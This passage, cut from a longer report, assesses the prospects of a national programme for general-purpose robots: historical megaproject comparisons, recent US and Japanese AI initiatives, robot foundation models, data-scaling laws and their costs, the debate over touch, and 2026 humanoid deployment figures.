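The Moon race is an even closer comparison. The Soviet Union also tried to land people on the Moon, with capable engineers and a clear goal, but its N1 rocket failed in all four launches between 1969 and 1972, and the government gave up. People who call for a similar programme for robots cite Apollo, not the N1. Estimating the odds of success from Apollo alone gives an answer that is too high, even for projects with the same goal in the same decade.

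Three later programmes are more useful for judging a robot project, because their goals were closer to information and intelligence.

The Human Genome Project succeeded. It began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. It finished in 2003, two years early and slightly under budget, though about 8% of the genome remained too difficult to read until 2022. Biologists had been reading DNA since the 1970s, so the work consisted largely of making a known method faster and cheaper. They could measure their progress by counting the letters they had read. From 1998, competition from a private company, Celera, also gave the public laboratories a reason to hurry. Wellerstein notes that the sequence arguably did little by itself, but the project created tools and methods that other researchers used.

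A programme can meet its technical targets and still fail because it chose the wrong approach at the start. This happened to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which helped prompt DARPA's Strategic Computing. Between 1982 and 1992 Japan's industry ministry spent more than 50 billion yen on computers meant to reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The project's engineers chose logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules, and built special parallel machines for it. The machines worked, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy specialised ones, and writing down rules turned out to be a poor way to give a computer common sense.

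The European Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, resembled Kawato's plan more closely. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a working model of the human brain within ten years. The project was expected to cost about €1 billion and spent around €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter objecting to its management and narrow aims, and its leaders and plans were then changed. It produced a detailed brain atlas and shared computing tools, but no simulated human brain. Scientists did not know which details of the brain a simulation had to include, and funding could not resolve their disagreement. The Atom Project would have faced the same difficulty, because its plan was to understand the brain first and then use that understanding to build the robot.

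Three cases are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that the Genome Project's advantages matter more than the size of the budget. A cleaning robot project would fall between the Genome Project and the Fifth Generation, because people could measure the result but the method might still turn out to be wrong.

### Recent calls for a national AI project

Recent calls for such a programme mostly concern software. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation, according to the news site MeriTalk. The commission used the term to mean systems at least as good as people at every mental task. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes that the commission gave no specific funding plans. The commission's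 report treated humanoid robots as something to restrict, according to AI News' *Manhattan Project 2.0*.

In May 2025 the US Department of Energy issued its own call for a "new Manhattan Project" for AI. An opinion column, QOSHE's *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* (2025), attacked the call for putting science in the service of the state. The Genesis Mission followed that November, to speed up research with AI and powerful computers. A year later about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion, much of it in computing and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

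Genesis is unlike the Manhattan Project in most respects. In a single year, 0.4% of US output would provide about 25 times the agencies' $5 billion. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Genesis also has no single end point. Its director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on research each year, but it would be hard to prove that productivity had exactly doubled. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that Gil and two laboratory directors declined to define success by one moonshot.

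Robots are not prominent in the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes 12 of the larger ones, which cover subjects such as fusion, rare earths, chip design and RNA. None of the 12 is a robot project, though some of the other 285 may be. Faster materials research could still help robot makers indirectly, for example by leading to better motors.

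American policy on robots has so far dealt mainly with trade. In July 2026 the communications regulator stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, unless they get special approval. In October the president declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. The law firm Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that this could lead to tariffs or quotas, and possibly to incentives for investment in American production. Such restrictions may protect domestic manufacturers, but they could also make parts more expensive for laboratories trying to build better robots.

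Japan has come closer to a national robot project. *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the country's revised strategy aims for 10 million AI-powered robots in 18 sectors by 2040 and pays for a Japanese AI model to control them. TaxHeal's *Japan’s answer to its worker shortage* (2026) puts the public money at up to one trillion yen, about $6.1 billion, over five years. That is up to 200 billion yen a year, four times what Kawato asked for, without adjusting for inflation. It is easier to count robots than to check whether one has the intelligence of a five-year-old, but 10 million simple machines could meet the target even if none were general-purpose.

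### Can a sponsor now buy what was missing?

In 2003 nobody had a method for building a robot child that could simply be repeated on a larger scale, so Kawato's plan began with brain research. Robot makers now have a method they can scale up. They can pay people to record tasks by teleoperation, rent computers and train a robot foundation model on the recordings. If more data and computing reliably produce more skill, a large part of robotics becomes something like uranium enrichment, a known process that a rich sponsor can run on an enormous scale.

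A government could afford the recordings. If an hour of recorded work costs $50, including the robot, 50,000 operators each working 2,000 hours would produce 100 million hours in a year for $5 billion. The workforce would be well under half the Manhattan Project's at its peak, and Japan's robot budget could cover the cost. If 10 million robots eventually used the resulting software, the recordings would add $500 to the price of each. Buyers would be less of a problem because only the sponsor would have to tolerate the high initial cost.

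The comparison with uranium is imperfect because physicists could estimate how much they needed for a bomb, and each extra gram was as useful as the one before. Genome Project scientists also knew roughly how many letters of DNA they had to read. But nobody knows whether a reliable cleaning robot needs 100 million hours of recordings or 100 billion, and the thousandth recording of someone wiping the same table probably teaches it very little. Recordings made with today's grippers also can't teach a robot to feel anything the grippers have no sensors for, and some of the data may lose its value when better hands arrive.

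Private companies are already buying data and computing, so public money would add less by buying more of the same. It could do more by paying for recordings that every laboratory may use, several unusual hand designs, and independent tests in ordinary homes. A careful sponsor would buy the data in stages. It might pay for one million hours of recordings, measure how often the robot fails in homes it has never entered, then pay for ten million and measure again. If failures fell steadily, the case for a much larger programme would be strong. If they levelled off, the sponsor would have learned this for about $500 million instead of $5 billion, and could spend the rest on robot hands.

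This approach only works for measurable goals. Operators can record how they load a dishwasher, and testers can count the broken plates. A sponsor who wanted a conscious machine would have no equivalent recordings to buy and no failure rate to track.

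## Can more data and computing give robots general skills?

More data and bigger models make robots more skilled, and in several experiments from 2025 and 2026 the gain was regular enough to fit a curve. The curves suggest that making robots reliable in unfamiliar homes with data alone would be very expensive. If the trend in one experiment continued, cutting the failure rate from 25% to 5% would take about 200 times as much data. Companies are buying recordings on a huge scale anyway. Many are videos of people's hands at work, which show how objects move but not how the objects feel to the touch.

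### How a robot foundation model works

Engineers usually begin with a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on images and text from the web. It can identify a mug and the cupboard where mugs usually go, but it can't move anything. The engineers add a part that produces movements and train the network on recordings of physical work. In Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model, the vision-language part has about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the movement part has 860 million.

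Each recording contains camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, an instruction such as "close the microwave" and the movements that followed. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the recorded movements as likely as possible, by maximising the average of

log π_θ(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*)

Here *o* is what the robot observed, *ℓ* is the instruction, *a* is the next short sequence of movements, and π_θ is the probability the network assigns to those movements.

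*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi, describes a network trained in the usual stages. In pretraining, the network learned from more than 100,000 hours of people working with handheld grippers that record their own motion. A second stage adapted it to robot arms and everyday instructions, using about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from real robots. Engineers then fine-tuned it on four new jobs, including loading laundry and refilling a printer, with fewer than ten hours of recordings per job on average, and it succeeded in 75% of trials.

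A robot can also improve through practice. It attempts a task many times, in simulation or on the real machine, and a person or program scores the attempts. Training then makes the successful movements more likely. Google tried this around 2016 with a group of arms that practised picking things up, according to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*.

Google DeepMind helped establish the practice of training robot models on both web data and robot data. Its 2023 model, RT-2, represented movements as text so one network could learn from both. Google reported that RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, up from 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. In 2025, Gemini Robotics 1.5 used one model to plan and another to control the robot's movements, and some skills learned from one type of robot's data worked on another type.

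Physical Intelligence has tested that kind of transfer more strictly. It had recordings of smaller robots folding laundry, but none of a large pair of industrial arms doing so. Its model π0.7 folded shirts with the large arms in 80% of trials. Ten expert operators, also using those arms to fold shirts for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model also changed its grip to suit the bigger robot. This is good evidence that a skill can transfer between robots, though the company admits that its dataset is now too large for anyone to be sure which tasks are new.

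### What the scaling curves measure

Researchers call a curve that relates performance to data, model size or computing a scaling law. In November 2025 Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* presented one for robots:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*_c/*D*)^α

*L* is the model's error in predicting the next movement in a task, *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D*_c and α are constants that researchers fit to the results. If α were 0.3, doubling the data would cut the error by about 19%. The company had 270,000 hours of recordings. Its models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving, so more data is of little use to a model that is too small.

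Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a study by Nvidia and two universities, used video from cameras on people's heads. They trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and found that the error followed

*L* = *a* − *b* log *D*

almost exactly (*R*² = 0.9983, where 1 is a perfect fit). Under this law, each doubling of the data takes the same amount off the error. *Motus2* (2026) found the same shape with two-lens cameras and *λ0* (2026) found it with data for humanoids. It can't hold forever, because a straight line eventually predicts an error below zero.

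These curves measure how well a model predicts movements, but customers care whether the robot completes the task. Zheng and colleagues found that models with lower error also got further through real tasks. Xiaomi's researchers measured success directly, in rooms and with objects that were absent from the training data. The robots did have practice data for all four tasks, which were storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa.

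| Hours of pretraining recordings | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 | 53% |
| About 10,000 | 69% |
| About 20,000 | 75% |

A power law fits the last three rows well. Failure fell from 47% to 25% while the data grew eightfold, so α = log(47/25)/log 8, or about 0.30. The fitted curve is

failure rate = 25% × (20,000/*D*)^0.30

and it gives 31% at 10,000 hours, exactly as measured. To bring failures down to 5%, *D* would have to be about 200 times larger, or 4 million hours. For 1% it would have to be about 800 million hours.

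Those two numbers are too uncertain to plan a budget around, because three data points are too few to determine the exponent. With an exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.3, reaching 5% would take about 1.1 million hours, and with 0.2 it would take more than 60 million. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, including model size. In the same tests, success rose from 61% to 75% and then 79% as the model grew from about 2 to 5 and then 10 billion parameters.

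Language models offer a much firmer basis for extrapolation. Some of their scaling trends hold over a range of more than ten million to one, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, while the robot experiments above cover a range of 20 to one at most. The choice of curve also matters. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted several curves to models of up to 2 billion parameters that predict what a robot's cameras will see, then tested the curves on models of 4 and 8 billion. The ordinary power law's errors were two to three times as large as those of a version whose slope could change. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* found that the constants also depend heavily on the task and the design of the network, so a curve fitted to one task, such as folding shirts, can't be used to budget for another, such as changing a nappy.

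### Variety and precision

Robots learn more general skills from an hour of new experience than from another hour of the same thing. Physical Intelligence trained one model without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which reviews earlier scaling studies, similarly finds that new environments and objects often help more than repeated demonstrations in the same conditions.

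Poor recordings can even make a network perform worse. When people fold shirts in different ways and at different speeds, the network may average their methods into one that works badly. Physical Intelligence therefore labels recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and asks for fast, high-quality work when the robot is working. It trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of its laundry data and on all of it. Performance kept rising as worse recordings were added with labels, but could fall when the labels were left out.

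Precise work needs far more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied three tasks, including putting a peg in a hole, and found that the number of demonstrations *N* needed for a given success rate followed

log *N* = *a* + *b*/(*P* − *c*)

where *P* is the permitted error and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Take the simplest case, with *c* equal to zero, and suppose that tightening the tolerance from 2 mm to 1 mm takes ten times as many demonstrations. Tightening it again to half a millimetre would then take a hundred times as many. At some point it becomes cheaper to buy a better gripper, or a funnel that guides the peg.

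Robots can reach high reliability on a single job with far fewer than 800 million hours of data. In April 2026 Generalist AI reported 99% average success on three jobs, servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones, after about one hour of robot recordings for each. Models without pretraining averaged 19%, and the company's previous model averaged 64%. The new model had more pretraining data, about half a million hours, but also better algorithms, so data alone doesn't explain the improvement. Xiaomi's curve is for a robot working in an unfamiliar room without practising there first. That requirement accounts for much of the cost of a general-purpose robot, and a factory can avoid it by letting the robot practise on site.

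Robots also need less and less practice to learn a new task. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that was shown a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. It then succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, with no further training. Five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%.

### Is there a 100,000-year data gap?

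The best-known estimate of how much data robots lack comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), by Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of robot recordings made by teleoperation held about one year of data and took under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

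The collection rate is the weakest part of this calculation, and it was out of date within months. Generalist AI had 31 years of recordings by November 2025 and was adding more than a year's worth every week. One data company, Micro1, now gathers over 160,000 hours of video a month, according to Humanoid.guide's *Human video data emerges as key to training humanoid robots*. That is about 220 years of video annually. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article about workers who sell such recordings, reports that the Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years with help from up to 600,000 people. At JD's planned rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 175 years, or between seven and eight years if the rate doubled every year.

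Goldberg would object that most of this is video of people, which lacks the motor commands that robots need. He did not expect anyone to work out how to recover exact finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. The EgoScale results weaken that objection, since noisy estimates of hand positions were good enough to improve real robots. But they don't remove it, because Zheng and colleagues still needed some matched human and robot recordings, and then more robot demonstrations for each task.

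It is also doubtful that robots need as much data as language models. A robot model starts with a network that can already recognize a dishwasher, so it only has to learn movement from its recordings. But it learns less from each hour if many of the recordings are nearly identical. Industry estimates are even higher than Goldberg's. An executive at the data company Encord thinks a home robot will need five times the contents of YouTube, according to Inc. Russia. YouTube holds about 280,000 years of video, so that would be 1.4 million years. Encord's business depends on demand for training data, so this estimate deserves some suspicion.

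Goldberg proposes combining machine learning with conventional engineering so that robots can start work early and collect data as they go. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has gathered 200,000 hours of data from parcel-sorting machines, according to a seminar notice from MIT LIDS. That is about 23 years, compared with one year in the dataset behind the famous estimate, but it comes from a narrow set of jobs.

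### Ways to fill the gap

The main methods differ in cost and in how closely the data resemble what a robot will experience. The equipment prices in the table come from *AoE* (2026), a study of low-cost data collection.

| Method | Equipment per collector | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, often in data factories | Over $50,000 | Records the robot's own movements | Slow, and operators often feel nothing |
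| Handheld grippers | $300–800 | Motion that transfers easily to robot grippers | Leaves out fingers |
| Headsets and sensor gloves | Over $2,000 | Records whole hands in real workplaces | Human hands differ from robot hands |
| Simulation and world models | Mostly computing | Years of practice in hours | Poor at contact, cloth and liquids |
| Robots at work | Customers pay for part of it | Shows real failures | Repetitive, and needs useful robots first |

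Teleoperation can cost much less than the table suggests (the hardware for ALOHA cost under $20,000), but it still needs a robot for every operator. The Chinese company AgiBot runs a 3,000-square-metre data factory with a mock convenience store, according to Hindustan Times. Results still seem to improve with more of this kind of data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success on 25 tasks kept rising as recordings from real robots grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, on three types of robot.

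Filming people is cheaper than teleoperating robots and sometimes produces better training data. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a robot trained on 30 minutes of video of a person serving bread succeeded at the task 95% of the time. The same network trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation succeeded 65% of the time, partly because people move more smoothly and pause less when they use their own hands. This comparison covered only one task, so the advantage may not apply to others.

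Current prices for robot training data may not last where they depend on paying workers little or nothing for recordings. Some Chinese factory workers get an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour for wearing a camera, 易 reports, while the company Shift pays up to $30. Valori's *Filmare i propri gesti per addestrare i robot* cites an investigation of six Indian factories where workers got nothing for recordings that were later sold to technology companies. None of the companies questioned said it had asked the workers directly for consent.

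Preparing footage for training costs more than filming it. An expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) put filming at about 100 yuan an hour and preparation at 500 to 700 yuan, for a total of roughly $85 to $115. At $100 an hour, the 4 million hours from Xiaomi's curve would cost $400 million, which a large company could afford, and the 800 million hours would cost $80 billion. Automatic labelling may reduce the cost. Xiaomi's researchers used a vision-language model to label all 100,000 hours of their footage in about two weeks.

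Simulation has worked very well for walking. Handling objects is harder to simulate because errors in friction and contact too small to see can decide whether a robot holds a glass or drops it. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* describes a project at the Allen Institute for AI that generated 5,704 hours of practice in 94,200 simulated settings. Real robots could then put an apple on a plate, but the researchers did not attempt cloth, food or tight insertions. Human demonstrations can make simulated practice much faster. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand took 50 hours to learn hammering from a detailed scoring system alone, and about six hours when it also had 25 human demonstrations.

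World models are neural networks that predict how a scene will change, and engineers can use them as simulators without writing out the physics. They predict poorly in situations unlike their training data, so they make real recordings more useful but don't replace them. π0.7 instead uses a world model that generates an image of what the scene should look like a few moments later, which the robot tries to match. The image was essential when the company asked a robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because all its recordings showed the food going the other way.

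Robots at work may become the largest source of data. One Californian executive told Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could gather data much faster than YouTube gathers video. Running day and night, they would record 10,000 years of experience a year. YouTube has averaged about 14,000 years of video annually since it began, so the claim holds only if each robot's several cameras are counted separately. Even so, such a fleet would close Goldberg's gap, measured in hours, in ten years. But 10,000 robots that pack the same boxes all day would add little variety, and companies can't sell that many useful robots until they have solved a good part of the problem.

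### Does the lack of touch matter?

Rodney Brooks argued in 2025 that humanoids will not become dexterous by watching people. In his view, machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers already had good ways to record sound and light, and they have no comparable way to record touch. He described an experiment in which a woman lit a match easily, then took several times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips, although she could still see the match. If sight alone is a poor guide even for someone who has used her hands all her life, robots should learn dexterity poorly from video.

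Recent results contradict the strong version of this argument. In the EgoScale experiments, robots with 22 joints in each hand learned to separate one card from a deck, unscrew bottle caps and move liquid with a syringe. The network received images and joint positions but no touch readings. Pretraining on human video raised average success by 54% compared with no pretraining. The woman with numb fingers also managed to light the match eventually. Sight can reveal a good deal about contact, since a card visibly bends when a finger presses it.

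A few successful laboratory tasks don't refute Brooks's forecast that robots will still have poor dexterity beyond 2036. Cameras provide almost no useful information for some tasks, such as finding a key at the bottom of a bag or feeling whether a screw is cross-threaded.

Reports from late 2026 support both sides, depending on what "dexterity" means. The top robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, according to Hindustan Times. But Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, told the newspaper that they still can't match a human hand's sensitivity. A person can find a single grain of sand by touch. A robot's fingers can therefore make the right movements, but the robot lacks some of the information needed to choose them.

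Read (2024) makes a similar case in *Robotic Dexterity*, the plan behind the British programme for better robot hands. Human control of the arm and hand uses about ten sensors for every independently controlled movement, while robots have about two. Read also criticises the common practice of testing a robot's hardware by having a person do a job with it by remote control. If the person succeeds, engineers tend to conclude that the robot's body is good enough and only the software needs work, but a human brain is exceptionally good at making up for a clumsy tool. A robot with better fingers might manage the same job with much simpler software and less training data.

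Some companies are trying to record what cameras miss. Mecka AI, for instance, is developing gloves that measure how hard a person squeezes a glass. If such gloves become cheap and robots get comparable sensors, Brooks's objection will apply only to older video, not to learning from people in general. That video will still be useful for teaching a robot where to put its hands.

OpenAI did not design its general model Astra for robots, but when connected to a robot arm and its camera, Astra can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, Hindustan Times reports. Robot companies may therefore not have to pay for all the planning and visual understanding their machines need, because they can use models that other companies train for office work. However, painting is weak evidence of skill with touch, because a brush bends if the arm presses slightly too hard and a misplaced stroke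 breaks nothing.

### Who can afford to take part?

Robotics companies raised $33.4 billion from investors in the first half of 2026, more than the $28.7 billion they raised in all of 2025, according to PitchBook figures relayed by Inc. Russia. That is about $67 billion a year, over half of what the Apollo program's share of American output would equal today. The figures cover all robotics companies, so robot learning gets only part of the money. General AI companies are also buying training data. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the start-up Memories.ai pays gig workers to film tasks and says its customers include three frontier AI laboratories.

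This spending shuts small groups out of large-scale pretraining. At $85 to $115 an hour, the 20,000 hours in the EgoScale study would cost about $2 million, and 500,000 hours would cost around $50 million. Zheng and colleagues also used 256 advanced Nvidia processors for the first stage of training. A university group with one robot can't repeat such an experiment, and it can't properly check a company's scaling law if the company keeps its recordings private. Most of the evidence for these laws therefore comes from organisations that sell robots, robot software or the chips used to train them.

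Small groups can do more by using data and models that others release for free. The largest open set of robot demonstrations has only 3,500 hours, Understanding AI reports, but there is much more open video of people. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* lists a free collection of factory work with 10.8 billion frames, which is about 100,000 hours at 30 frames a second. Physical Intelligence has released an earlier model, π0.5, that anyone can fine-tune, but it is well behind the best. In Xiaomi's comparison on the four new jobs, π0.5 succeeded 40% of the time with the smaller set of recordings, against 75% for Xiaomi's own model.

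With an open model, a pair of $500 grippers and a cheap arm, a student can still teach a robot a new job in an afternoon. This setup is enough to test a new touch sensor, find out which recordings help most or show that a famous model fails when someone moves a lamp. The HumanEgo result needed half an hour of video. A group working at that scale can't build the most general robot, but it could discover a method that makes a million hours of recordings unnecessary, just as ALVINN's method made large amounts of computing power unnecessary in 1988.

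## How close are general-purpose robots, and how fast could they spread?

At the end of 2026, nobody sells a robot that can do many different household jobs reliably without help. Robots now feed parcels onto sorting lines at about human speed, and one folds laundry almost perfectly in homes that are new to it. But Figure's humanoid still fails almost half of its attempts at three chores in unfamiliar homes. Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of the year, many for performing, research or recording training data. If a much more capable design appeared, factories could probably build a few million a year about three years later.

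### Six jobs, and how well robots do them

When Rivière and Denain assessed robots in February 2026, they placed each task at one of five stages:

- Early research: robots have done only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in the lab: robots have shown the individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in the lab: robots have most of the necessary abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled conditions.
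- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in real places, but in a limited area or role.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, to the necessary standard of safety and quality, and earn their cost.

The table gives their ratings for six tasks and the best results they found.

| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse goods | Production deployment | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human |
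| Sorting packages | Validated in the lab | 95% in an hour-long demonstration | About a quarter |
| Folding laundry | Validated in the lab | 99.4% for napkins, 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | 60% for napkins, a fifth for towels, a tenth or less for jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | No overall figure; often fails at the first try | Slow, in videos sped up as much as tenfold |
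| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Unclear | 40% for a sandwich, 60% for grilling meat |
| Assembling furniture | Early research | No robot had tried the whole task | No figure |

Picking reached the top stage partly because a company can arrange a warehouse around the robot. Amazon keeps people out of the area where Vulcan works, and Vulcan calls for help with items it can't handle. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from containers, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 and still needs an employee to bring it to the right spot.

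Package sorting has changed most since February. By November, China Post was using 45 humanoids from Robotera to feed small parcels onto a sorting line in Hangzhou. Global Times' *Largest embodied AI robot cluster enters mass parcel-feeding duty at postal hub* reports that each robot handles more than 1,500 parcels an hour. Robotera (2026) describes that speed as comparable to an experienced worker's, and the company has put robots in 11 postal hubs in Guangdong province. This evidence seems enough to move package sorting up to the pilot deployment stage.

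Accuracy is less impressive. According to *Китайская Robotera рассчитывает отправить тысячи гуманоидных роботов сортировать посылки в 2027 году* (2026), a Russian article based on a Bloomberg report, Robotera claims only that its accuracy in Hangzhou is above 90%, with a top speed of about 1,200 parcels an hour. At that speed, one error in ten would leave people with 120 parcels an hour to correct at each robot. The speed figures may describe different months, and all of them come from Robotera. In August X Square Robot (2026) reported 1,816 parcels an hour at over 98% accuracy during a livestream, using a robot arm instead of a humanoid, so a human shape doesn't seem to help much with this job.

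Laundry folding has improved too. In July, Sunday Robotics announced that its robot Memo had folded laundry in unfamiliar homes with a 99.1% success rate, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). The garments ranged from baby clothes to 8XL shirts. If that rate applies to each garment, Memo would fold a load of 30 without a mistake about 76% of the time (0.991³⁰). That is probably good enough for most people, since a badly folded shirt does no harm. But laundry is the only skill Sunday counts as fully reliable, and the company set that standard itself. Memo is still learning to vacuum, put toys away, fasten zips and make coffee.

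For tidying, the best recent evidence is Figure's September trial in 30 homes. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts at three chores. Figure scored the attempts strictly. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and that an attempt failed if a person had to step in even once for safety. Small errors add up over so many toys, so the 56% success rate may reflect fairly good handling of single objects, but an owner would still often find the job unfinished.

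*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. This is compatible with the results for Memo and Figure's humanoid, because Sunday and Figure chose a few chores and trained robots for them, and a robot that is excellent at one chore can still be useless at most others.

Cooking remains far behind. The grilling robot in Rivière and Denain's survey needed people to peel and cut the ingredients, and no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad. In October 2026 the makers of a robot called Taku said that it could chop vegetables, according to ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026), but a cook also has to do things in the right order and at the right time. Physical Intelligence's air-fryer test illustrates the difficulty. Its robot succeeded in 5% of attempts without guidance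 and 95% with a person guiding it, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), and it could not make toast from a single command. The air-fryer task may also have been less new to the robot than it seemed, because the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

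Furniture assembly was the least advanced of the six. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held shelf planks in place while a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip. Furniture assembly has not since made progress comparable to that with parcels.

People who design hard tests for robots can also be too pessimistic. One roboticist set a series of household challenges that he thought would require a sense of touch, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots completed them within months using only cameras. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such simple machines could do (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*). However, Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on these challenges at around 52%, and the company had trained its robots specifically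 for most of them.

### Who is buying humanoids?

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 worldwide, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, while TechNode (2026) gives about 19,100. A Chinese industry group put shipments from China alone at over 40,000, according to 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026). Companies may disagree about whether to count robots with wheels as humanoids, or machines that a maker keeps for its own use as shipped.

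The sources agree that Chinese companies dominate humanoid shipments. AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about three-quarters of Counterpoint's total. In 2025 each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids, while Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most, according to Fortune (2026). IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000.

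These are still small numbers. Market Business News reports that five million industrial robots were at work in 2025 and that factories installed more than 600,000 that year.

How humanoids are used matters more than their number. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and recording training data. About 19% went to guiding and serving visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, so only about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from places such as theme parks and shops, and Counterpoint described factory and warehouse use as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

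TechNode's figures put more than 70% of shipments in the category "industrial and commercial", which seems to conflict with Counterpoint's figures. Both could be right, since a company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer. IDC (2026), another market-research firm, supports Counterpoint's account, finding that more than 85% of humanoids in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

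Sales of humanoid robots can grow without the robots doing the expected work. In an earlier report, *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, Counterpoint predicted that the world total would pass 100,000 by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of that year's installations. The total is on course, but those industries' share would have to rise about fourfold in a year or so.

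One of the best-documented factory jobs for a humanoid robot was at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where a Figure robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding during a ten-month pilot in 2025. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the plant's wireless network.

The average price of a Unitree humanoid robot fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, according to Hindustan Times. Part of that drop probably reflects the small, cheap model that Unitree introduced in 2024, so it doesn't mean that the same robot now costs 72% less. The cheapest humanoid in Daily Maverick's account, Noetix's Bumi, sells for under $1,600, but the company designed it to move and interact with people, not to do practical work.

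Weave's Isaac 1 home robot costs $7,999, or $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). Monthly payments would reach the full price in about 18 months, so the monthly plan is cheaper only for people who return or replace the robot before then. Weave promises that Isaac 1 will sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms. Its predecessor, Isaac 0, took 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load and relied on remote operators for trousers, underwear and pillowcases, according to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*.

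Hardware makers also no longer need to develop all the software themselves. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began a trial service that lets other companies train its models on their own recordings and run them over the internet (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). This could help a firm that understands laundries or warehouses but has no AI lab.

### What the current forecasts predict

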